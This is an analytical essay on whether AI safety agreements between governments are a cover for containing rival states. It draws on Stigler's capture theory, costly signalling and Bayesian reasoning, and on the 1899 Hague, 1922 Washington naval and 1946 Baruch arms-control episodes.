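# Are AI safety agreements a way to hold back rival countries?

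## What the suspicion claims and what would count as evidence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading developers to slow down for safety, and several of his competitors agreed. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a veiled call to "contain" China. President Donald Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI, wins," also opposed a slowdown because he thought the United States might lose its lead over China.

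Since long before AI, anyone who proposed limiting a dangerous technology has faced the question of whether the real target was the danger or a competitor. The American and Chinese governments now ask it of each other. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times* that American companies talk of slowing down to keep rivals from narrowing the gap. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated his remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) notes that a senior Chinese security official published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The American fear is that China would gain from any limit. Trump told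 Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes every form of "globalist regulation" of AI, and Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) adds that he has often warned that such rules could hold his country back in its race with China.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes compute, or processing power, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The United States restricts the sale of the best chips to China through export controls, which are national rules that ban the sale of listed goods to other countries or require a license for it. A safety agreement is any understanding between governments, binding or not, whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of a technology. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

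Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, described how US policy looks contradictory from Beijing. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to frontier compute. Her question is more about interests than dangers, and economists have a well-developed theory of how rules with a public purpose come to serve private interests.

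### How a rule can serve those it restrains

Regulatory capture is the usual name for cases where rules that should restrain an industry end up serving it. The idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in the article that made it famous, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. That article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler listed what an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices.

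Stigler put the most weight on control over who can enter an industry. American oil refiners enjoyed import quotas that cost the public some $5 billion a year, when half that sum in cash would have suited them equally well. Stigler argued that they preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. In September 2026, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On Stigler's account, they seldom do, and the rules they ask for are ones that keep others out.

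Stigler's method is also useful, because he inferred motives without reading anyone's letters. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to them, had good reason to want the limits low. Stigler compared the states and found that the law allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed less), and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with road quality has a legitimate explanation, since heavy trucks damage weak roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station and only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway. The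 number of stations a truck serves does not change how much it wears the road. When a competitor's interest explains a detail like this and the stated purpose does not, that is about the best evidence of motive an outsider can find in the text of a rule.

According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" in his most famous sentence, which says that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Stigler himself acknowledged that politics reduces what an industry gets. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. A strong state that wants an international regime likewise needs weaker states to sign, and occasional concessions to them would not show that the regime as a whole serves their interests.

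Steven Salop and David Scheffman made the general idea precise in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), which compares two ways of hurting a competitor. A large firm that slashes its prices loses money at once, and faster than its smaller rival does, in the hope of later profits that may never come. A firm that raises its rival's costs can profit immediately, because the rival produces less and the firm can then charge more or sell more, even if the rival stays in business. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

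Such a rule benefits the leader if it raises the price at which the leader can sell the same output as before by more than it raises the leader's average cost. Suppose a new licence adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit and 4 to the leader's. If buyers will take the same quantity at any price, the price rises by 10 and the leader gains 6 per unit. If buyers readily stop buying as the price rises, and it goes up by only 3, the leader loses 1 per unit. A firm can therefore profit from a rule that also burdens the firm itself, so a proposer's willingness to accept some of the burden doesn't prove good faith. It is even weaker evidence between states, because a firm wants profit, but a government that cares about its strength relative to an adversary may accept an outright loss if the adversary loses more.

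None of this explains why the public goes along. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered this with the example of the laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for those laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for the day. Regulators were content too, he wrote, because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances succeed best when they address a serious public concern. Finding that bootleggers support a law helps show who will profit from it, but not whether drink ruins families. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle observed that scholars had since applied the theory to subjects including antitrust and the North American trade agreement, so its use across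 borders is not new.

### Capture between states

People who speak of "capture" in diplomacy may mean that companies steer their own government. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made this charge against Amodei when he said that the slowdown proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt by an early leader to lock in its position with rules that hold back newer rivals. This kind of capture would benefit a firm, and its victims may well be other firms in the same country.

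People may also mean that a strong state shapes an international regime to suit itself, with or without prompting from its companies. Beijing's complaint is mostly this one. When American agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability, China's Commerce Ministry replied that the practice was common and that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Li Yong, a trade researcher in Beijing cited by Sputnik, combined the two charges, saying that the slowdown was a story that capital tells to protect itself and that it also served American hegemony.

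The suspicion that companies steer a government's AI rules is best kept separate from the suspicion that a state uses such rules against its rivals, because a policy can serve one aim and work against the other. Export controls take away a chip designer's customers in the rival country, so a government that uses them to hold back an adversary is acting against the wishes of one of its own large companies. A licensing scheme for big models could crush domestic start-ups without affecting a foreign competitor. To show that companies steered a government, a researcher would look for lobbying records, early drafts and meeting diaries, and ask who at home bears the burden. Showing that a state shaped an agreement to its advantage would mean checking the text for exemptions and vetoes and finding out who controls the inspectors. People who oppose limits also have interests, which deserve the same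 scrutiny. For example, Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks of AI as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips.

### Who gains from a limit

Whether a limit "favours" one state depends heavily on forecasts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose state A has an AI capability of 100 on some agreed scale and state B has 70. If A is forecast to gain 20 points a year and B 25, the gap of 30 would shrink by 5 a year and B would catch up in six years. A freeze, which holds each party at its present level, would preserve A's lead for as long as it lasted, so B would have good reason to call it containment.

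If A instead gains 40 a year while B still gains 25, then without a limit the gap widens by 15 points a year. The same freeze would now keep B from falling further behind, and the objections would come from hawks in the leading country.

A common ceiling, by contrast, sets the same limit for every party and lets those below it keep growing until they reach it. With a ceiling of 150 and the original growth rates, A reaches the limit after 2.5 years and B after 3.2, and they stay level from then on. A loses the rest of its lead, which would otherwise have lasted until the sixth year, but B never overtakes it.

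| A's lead over B after ten years | No limit | Freeze today | Ceiling at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 20 a year, B gains 25 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| A gains 40 a year, B gains 25 | 180 | 30 | 0 |

Who gains from a limit depends on growth rates as well as on who leads, and each government has to guess the other's rate. Even if they agreed on the rates, each could conclude that a limit favors the other side. Suppose A starts at 100 and gains 30 a year, while B starts at 70 and gains 25. After ten years they stand at 400 and 320. A's lead has grown from 30 to 80, which suggests that a freeze at the start would have helped B. But B has also risen from 70% of A's capability to 80%, which suggests that a freeze would have helped A.

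The gap in the real race can also be measured by performance or by time. The *Global Times* experts relied on a figure from Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead measures the gap in time, citing an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The first figure makes it look as if China has almost caught up, while a seven-month lag that holds steady from year to year looks more like a stable American lead.

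The invented example also treats the two growth rates as independent, whereas ChinaTalk argues that they are linked. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and on past trends this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. By one estimate, distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, and Chinese laboratories also save money by adopting methods that others have already proved. A follower that relies on copying the leader will slow down when the leader does. Suppose that 10 of B's 25 points a year come from copying A, and that A alone decides to stop. At 25 points a year B would close the gap of 30 in 1.2 years; without the 10 points from copying, it would need two. B would not lose those points immediately, since it could go on learning from models that A had already released, and the estimates behind the argument are rough. But if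 the effect is even half as large as ChinaTalk argues, a pause helps the follower less than American officials fear, and a call for one is weaker evidence of naivety or bad faith than it first appears.

### Five tests

Since the effect of a limit is so uncertain, it makes a poor guide to what its author intended. A government's behaviour is a better one, and a sceptic can put five questions to any government or company that proposes a limit:

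1. Does the proposer bind itself?
2. Does the limit fall equally on everyone?
3. Does the proposer's conduct at home match its proposal abroad?
4. Does the proposer accept inspection?
5. What do its private records say?

Sacks applied the test of self-binding bluntly. He wrote that companies that find their own unreleased models frightening should slow down and stop pretending that they need anyone's permission. This is a little unfair, because a sincere proposer may refuse to act alone if its competitors would carry on. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei as arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. A fairer test is whether the proposer would accept the limit on the same day as everyone else, though taking a first step alone would be stronger evidence. Even then, by Salop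 and Scheffman's arithmetic, accepting a burden proves little if the proposer can carry it more easily than its rivals.

It is hard to judge from a rule's wording whether it treats countries equally. Yandle recalls that the weavers of London secured a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to have London's dimensions. In AI, a cap on compute would bind American laboratories first, because they have the most compute. A ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, would fall heavily on the open-source community that Xi Jinping presents China as pioneering. Either could be a sensible safety measure, but the side with more to lose would suspect that it was the target. The sceptic should therefore ask who would have to change their plans, and whether the proposal makes a distinction that safety does not justify, as in the case of the Texan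 railway stations.

A government's conduct at home is useful evidence because foreigners can observe much of it without permission, in statutes, budgets and prosecutions. If a government urges restraint on others but lets its own developers do as they please, that supports the suspicion. A government that asks for no restraint from anyone is at least consistent. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, for example, opposes a moratorium and also says that AI companies can regulate themselves. In China, the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and the question is whether that system constrains Chinese developers as much as foreign ones. Strict rules at home are not conclusive, though, because a state may police its AI companies to protect consumers or control speech and have no particular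 interest in the dangers that an international agreement would address.

Inspection is more demanding, because it exposes cheating. It also exposes military and commercial secrets that a state may have honest reasons to guard, so a refusal is ambiguous. An offer can be ambiguous too, because a government may propose inspection on terms it knows the other side will reject, and get credit for openness without being inspected. One test is whether the proposer would first admit the same inspectors, with the same powers, to its own laboratories.

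Private records (minutes, cables, internal memoranda) come closest to showing what officials thought, since officials wrote them for colleagues and not for the public. But even these can mislead, because an official who fears a technology may present a treaty to a reluctant defence ministry as a way of weakening the enemy, if that is the argument the ministry will accept. Archives also open only after decades, if at all, so older agreements on other technologies are far better documented than anything yet attempted on AI.

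### Why words prove little

Inspection and self-restraint are stronger evidence than speeches because they are harder to fake. Political scientists call an act a costly signal when a state with hidden motives would lose too much by imitating it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can send one. They can tie their hands, by ensuring that failing to follow through will hurt them later, typically with their own public. Or they can sink costs, by using resources now that they will not get back, as when they mobilise troops. In the equilibria of his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international bodies, which may influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals.

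In AI, a government ties its hands when it writes a limit on its own developers into law, and sinks a cost when it shuts down an expensive training run. Admitting inspectors does some of both, because it exposes secrets immediately and makes later cheating riskier. These steps are evidence of sincerity only if they burden an insincere government more than a sincere one, and a state that cancels a training run that has already failed gives up nothing. Fearon was writing about foreign policy interests in general and threats in particular, so his results apply to offers of restraint only by analogy.

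Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference the expense makes. Let an observer believe with some prior probability that a state is sincere, and otherwise that it is strategic, meaning that it wants the limit only to hold back a rival. After the state performs some act, the probability that it is sincere becomes

P(sincere | act) = P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ [P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) + P(act | strategic) × P(strategic)].

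These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. An observer starts with a 50% prior that a state is sincere, and then its leader gives a speech about the dangers of AI. If 90% of both sincere and strategic states would give such a speech, the probability of sincerity stays at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%. If the state then accepts inspection, which 60% of sincere states but only 10% of strategic ones would do, the probability rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. If it refuses, the probability drops to about 31%, a smaller change because many sincere states would also refuse.

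An observer's prior still matters after one piece of evidence. Someone who began at 20%, which is probably higher than where a security official in either capital would start, would reach only 60% after the same inspection. Counting every favourable sign at full strength would also be a mistake, because some may share a cause. A government that passes a strict law and then admits inspectors may have done both because of an election, for example, and the second act then adds less than applying the formula twice would suggest.

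Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows that a threat can carry information even when it is cheap talk, with no direct penalty for making it. States know that changing how others see their intentions is dangerous, but they threaten anyway when they are resolved enough. A safety proposal that alarms the proposer's own allies or industries may likewise be evidence of sincerity. If 90% of sincere states and 75% of strategic ones would make such a proposal, an observer who was 50% confident that the proposer was sincere should become about 55% confident, which is too small a gain to base a treaty on.

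The same formula applies to the accuser. If a call to slow down is evidence of a plan to contain China, then a refusal to slow down must be at least some evidence against one. The experts in the *Global Times* saw containment in both. They didn't strictly contradict themselves, because they were talking about company heads in one case and officials in the other, but a theory that every American position confirms gets no real support from any of them. American anxiety about China is similarly weak evidence if no measurement could calm it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Talk of China "catching up" continued even though evaluations had put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year.

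### Mixed motives and real dangers

Most governments are both sincere and strategic, though treating these as separate types simplifies the algebra. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose reassessment of Stigler is the subject of Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), gives two domestic examples. American law requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many small banks out of the business. It is more useful to look at cases where safety and advantage conflict, and see which one the proposer gives up, than to ask whether such rules are "really" about safety or competition. A state that wants a limit both because it fears the technology and because it is ahead will behave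 just like a purely sincere one until someone offers it a safer agreement that would end its lead.

A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. A state or company that would profit from a limit has good reason to look for dangers, and perhaps to exaggerate the ones it finds, so its evidence needs to be checked independently by examining the technology. Sacks told the AI companies to stop presenting their wish to slow down as pure altruism, given the enormous liability they would face if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He may well be right about the motive, but the companies have reason to fear that liability only if their products can enable such an attack.

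## Arms limits at The Hague in 1899 and Washington in 1922

On 24 August 1898 Count Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, gave the diplomats in St Petersburg a note from Tsar Nicholas II inviting their governments to a conference on reducing armaments. The historian Carlton Hayes, whom Econlib quotes, called the move sensational, doubly so because it came from Russia, whose ruler had little reputation as a liberal or a pacifist.

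Russia had a practical reason to want a halt. Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) repeats a story from the London *Daily Telegraph*'s correspondent in St Petersburg. By Easter 1898, he wrote, Germany and France had finished re-equipping their armies with better artillery, while Russia and Austria still faced the expense. Muraviev then took Witte, the finance minister, a paper by the minister for war. The story is second-hand and was published nine years later, but many delegates at The Hague suspected something similar. According to 239 Days' *The Collapse of the Long Peace* (2015), a popular history, they concluded that Russia had proposed the talks out of fear, because it was expanding in the Far East and could not also pay for modern rapid-fire field guns.

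Russia came close to admitting this in the Tsar's note, which complained of weapons that seem the most advanced today but are "destined to-morrow to lose all value" through some new discovery. The complaint was true, although the proposal was self-interested. New guns had done this to Russia's old ones, and every treasury in Europe had the same problem. A halt would not have been pure gain for Russia, since Germany and France already had their new guns and would presumably have kept them. Russia would mainly have saved money and avoided a costly race with Austria, which had not yet paid for its new guns either.

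A second circular, in January 1899, repeated the aim of "placing a term on the present progressive augmentation of armaments", in the translation in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*. Papers Past's *The Disarmament Scheme*, a news cable of the time, lists the other subjects as milder rules of warfare, mediation, and optional arbitration. On armaments, the delegates resolved only that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable" and that governments should look into it. Because the programme also covered other subjects, they could still agree on a court for voluntary arbitration.

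Suspicion of Russia doesn't fully explain the failure to agree on arms limits at The Hague, because Germany objected to discussing them at all, whoever proposed it. Before the second conference, in 1907, the United States reserved the right to raise the subject again. The German government declared itself "absolutely opposed", and the Kaiser threatened to send no delegates if disarmament was on the agenda. The 1907 conference repeated the 1899 resolution and observed that military spending had grown considerably in almost every country since then.

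### Hughes's offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, recounted this history of failure on 12 November 1921, when he opened a conference of naval powers in Washington (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The United States was building 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the most heavily gunned warships) and, unlike Russia in 1899, could in time outbuild anyone. Hughes proposed that Britain, Japan and the United States stop building capital ships for ten years, and he named the ships each should scrap.

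| Hughes's proposal | New ships to scrap | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage scrapped | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan would also abandon eight ships it had planned but not begun. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, and some were over 60% complete. This was a strong offer by the test of self-binding, and Hughes made it in public. But it was not unilateral, as he said that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone.

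The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 (text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers, at 135,000 tons each for the two larger navies and 81,000 for Japan. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each country's limit was close to the size of the fleet it would keep, so the treaty worked much more like a freeze than a common ceiling.

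The signatories had to disable the ships they were giving up within six months of the treaty's coming into force and finish scrapping them within 18 months, by sinking them, breaking them up, or converting them into targets. They also had to tell one another when they laid down a replacement ship, when they completed it, and its dimensions. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that people can see, so the parties needed much less verification than they would have for something small.

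Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. His limits for cruisers and destroyers were 450,000 tons for each of the larger navies and 270,000 for Japan, with a separate allowance for submarines. The treaty included none of these limits. It restricted individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build.

### Reading Tokyo's telegrams

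Japan's naval planners had long insisted on 70% of American strength. Sadao Asada explains why in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), based on Japanese naval records. The planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, Japan would face odds of 1.43 to 1, just short of what an attacker needed. At 60%, the odds would be 1.67 to 1. American planners had made a similar calculation, and the Japanese knew this because in October 1920 they had obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for a Pacific offensive. Planners in both navies thought the ten-point difference might decide a war, though it looked like haggling to the public.

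Hughes also had secret intelligence from Herbert Yardley's bureau in New York, later known as the American Black Chamber, which the State and War Departments paid to break foreign codes. According to NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, on 2 December 1921 the bureau decoded telegram number 700, which Tokyo had sent four days earlier to the head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō. It instructed him to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America, and allowed him to retreat from 10:7 to 10:6 if pressed. Hughes therefore only had to keep pressing, and Japan agreed to 10:6 about a week later. Yardley's biographer warns that his life story "may be only 80 percent true", but the U.S. Army also credits the bureau with giving American negotiators a powerful advantage, and puts its output at nearly 5,000 messages.

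Still, the telegram probably mattered less than Yardley thought. Hughes had settled on 10:6 by 12 November, when he made the offer, and Tokyo sent the telegram later. He was already calling the ratio essential in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a reply to a message of 17 November. If Asada is right, Katō had decided on hearing Hughes's speech that Japan must accept. On 2 December, the day Yardley's staff decoded the telegram, Katō hinted to Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he might accept 60%. The minutes, which a State Department official read out years later and Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* preserves, have him asking how he could justify that figure to his own people if he conceded it.

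Hughes made some concessions despite what he knew. Katō wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just joined the fleet and that Hughes had marked for scrapping. Katō said the Japanese public would resent losing it. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. In return, the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, and the ceilings rose from the original plan's 500,000 and 300,000 tons. Katō also asked for a ban on new fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes at first doubted that Americans would let a treaty stop them from fortifying their own possessions, but then agreed to consider the ban as part of a general settlement.

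In one sense the United States bargained in bad faith, because it invited Japan to negotiate while secretly reading the Japanese delegation's instructions and learning how far it would concede. This surely made Hughes more confident about holding out for 60%. But the decrypts affected how the parties divided the gains from an agreement. They did not release the United States from the limits it signed, and it still had to scrap its ships. A sceptic who learned of the decrypts would have reason to distrust American negotiators, but little reason to think the United States meant to cheat on the treaty.

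### The two Katōs

The Japanese delegation split over whether the treaty was a trap. Katō Tomosaburō had drawn up the plan for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but knew that Japan couldn't pay for it. In February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget committee that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". He believed that modern wars depended on industry and trade as well as fleets, and that the essence of national defence was to avoid war with America by diplomacy. A limit on both navies would hold back the American navy more, because it could grow faster. When others in the delegation complained of Anglo-American coercion, he cabled Tokyo that the coercion was a fantasy.

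His chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, was among those who complained. Kanji thought the United States was dictating an "unequal treaty" to replace Japan's supremacy in the Far East with American hegemony. He believed that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to parity, so 70% was already a concession. Both Katōs started from America's enormous industrial power, but Kanji drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a country able to turn its wealth into warships once fighting began needed fewer of them in peacetime, while a poorer country had to have its fleet ready at the start and win quickly. On this view, even an equal limit would have favoured the United States, because it covered finished ships but not shipyards and steel mills.

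Kanji telegraphed his dissent to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo behind his chief's back. Tomosaburō, who had already secured the support of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the navy's most revered figure, overruled him. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji was seen in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now."

### What the United States gave up

Whether the ratio cheated Japan depends partly on which ships one counts. Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo that he had used existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than picking a ratio for Japan. This came out "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", so he thought the offer liberal. A rough check using the tonnages in his proposal and the treaty gives Japan about 54% of American capital-ship tonnage if ships under construction are included at their finished size, and about 65% if only ships already afloat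 are counted.

So the choice of measure worked against Japan, and Kanji was right to be wary of it. But it also served Hughes's honest aim of stopping a building race. If its half-built ships hadn't counted, the United States would have had to give up 618,000 tons of them and get nothing in return. The measure is consistent with either motive, holding back Japan or stopping the race, unlike the Texas truck rules Stigler described, which road safety couldn't explain.

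The ban on fortifications gives Katō Tomosaburō's reading more support. The United States agreed to build no new bases or defences in the Philippines or Guam, from which its fleet would have had to operate in a war near Japan. The official who searched the minutes in 1936 concluded that the Americans had agreed "largely by way of concession to Japan". But the ban had some useful exemptions. Katō had asked for it to include Hawaii, and the Americans kept Hawaii out. The line for British possessions ran along 110° east, just far enough east to leave Britain free to build a base at Singapore. Japan accepted the ban in the Kuriles, Formosa and several other island groups, but not in its home islands.

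It is hard to say how much the United States lost by this. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, General Embick called the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral Standley thought it absurd to fortify them after failing to do so for 38 years. Norman Davis, who led the discussion, still believed that the United States had given up superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability that Japan had broken. The United States had other reasons for wanting a settlement. Britain and Japan gave up their alliance as part of it, and Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) puts better policies and conditions in the Far East first among American objectives, with arms limits to follow from them. An American official could sincerely want both to reduce the number of battleships and to restrain Japan in China.

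The $330 million already spent could not be recovered, so what Hughes gave up depends on whether Congress would have paid to finish the ships. Nobody can know, but there are reasons to doubt that it would have. In a 1921 naval spending bill, Congress asked the president to seek cuts with Britain and Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute says President Harding threatened the other powers with a race but also wanted a plan drastic enough to keep Congress's support. If the money was about to run out, Hughes was offering ships his country would never have finished in exchange for real ones, and his offer was a weaker signal of sincerity than it looked. But Congress might have found the money if Japan had refused and kept building. Tomosaburō had to plan for that possibility, and he had said that Japan would lose the race.

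### From signature to withdrawal

Both navies then put their money into what the treaty allowed. Each converted two unfinished capital ships into large aircraft carriers, among them Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping. The United States completed its two permitted battleships, while Japan laid down no new ones before the treaty expired and rebuilt its old ones within the rules. Competition moved to cruisers, which Japan built faster. When the powers met in London in 1930 to extend the limits, Japan had eight heavy cruisers in service and the United States had two. This counts against the theory that the United States designed the treaty to keep its lead, because it did not build the ships that would have kept it.

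The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* reports that at London Japan again accepted 60% for heavy cruisers, but about 70% across all the smaller types together. Japanese admirals had wanted 70% in heavy cruisers to make up for what a historical account from Aberystwyth University calls the "hated 60% ratio" in battleships. Katō Kanji, chief of the naval staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty. The navy then claimed that signing it had violated the Emperor's right of supreme command.

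His view had been gaining ground since 1922. Tomosaburō became prime minister that June, but he was dying of cancer, and his subordinates gained control of policy. The cuts had hit the officer corps hard. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth as large as the one before, and three of the officers who took part in the assassination plot of May 1932 came from the classes most affected. In February 1923 a new national defence policy named the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy of both army and navy, and predicted that "sooner or later a clash with our Empire will become inevitable." Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer, sees Kanji's influence in the policy. Tomosaburō reluctantly consented to it after the two general staffs had agreed on it. The limits held, but within a year of the signing, the suspicion that the ratio was a hostile act had become official doctrine.

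Yardley lent the doctrine some support in 1931 by publishing his story as *The American Black Chamber*. Readers in Tokyo who believed that the Americans had dictated the ratio could now learn how the Americans had known what Japan would accept.

Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, demanded parity at a further conference, and walked out in January 1936 when it was refused. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. If Japan wanted equality, or command of the western Pacific, Kanji had been right about the treaty, because waiting would not have turned its 60% ratio into parity. If it wanted safety from a richer rival, the treaty served it well for as long as both sides kept it. In 1934 Congress authorised the US navy to build up to the treaty limits, which it had still not reached after twelve years. In July 1940, with no treaty in force, Congress passed a single act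 authorising an expansion of about 70%, far more than Japan could match. But France had fallen to Germany by then, which gave Congress a reason to spend that it had not had in 1921.

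## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

The Washington treaty didn't need inspectors because nobody can hide a battleship while building it. The atomic bomb was much harder to limit, since a country that makes fuel for reactors is already doing much of the work of making bombs. In January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries to find a way to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb, so other countries could suspect that any plan it proposed was meant to preserve its monopoly.

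### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls on atomic energy the country should seek. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, knew the most about bombs. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they complied.

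Some of the consultants' reasons were practical. A single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive kind of uranium from the ordinary kind, would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were watching, because they could not look for a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of. But the consultants put more weight on rivalry. If every nation could run its own nuclear plants, with only a pledge not to use them for bombs, each would suspect the others, and the suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.

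The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work, from mining uranium onwards, and leave safe work to national laboratories. No nation would own atomic weapons, stockpiles of the materials for them, or the plants that produced those materials. This was feasible because every bomb and reactor needed uranium. An inspector who found a national separation plant would not have to work out what its managers intended, since the plant itself would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants on their own soil to fall back on.

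The consultants openly wanted a plan that would leave the United States "in a relatively secure position" if it failed, and they pointed out that the existing plants would still be on American soil during the transition. They set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to start the talks might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by up to a year. It said that secrets about building the bomb itself could be withheld until the last stage.

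These passages are weaker evidence of a plan for staying ahead than a suspicious reader in Moscow might have thought. The consultants were writing for an American public and a government that had asked for safeguards to protect itself, so they had to show that the plan was not reckless. They also told the public that the monopoly would not last, and they expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists on Acheson's committee, had earlier estimated that the lead would last only three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States was therefore offering to trade an advantage that would soon shrink anyway. This meant it was giving up less than it appeared to, but it also gave Americans a selfish reason to want the plan to succeed.

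### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents since the First World War, to present the American case. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, credits him with one major change to the consultants' plan, his insistence on penalties. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

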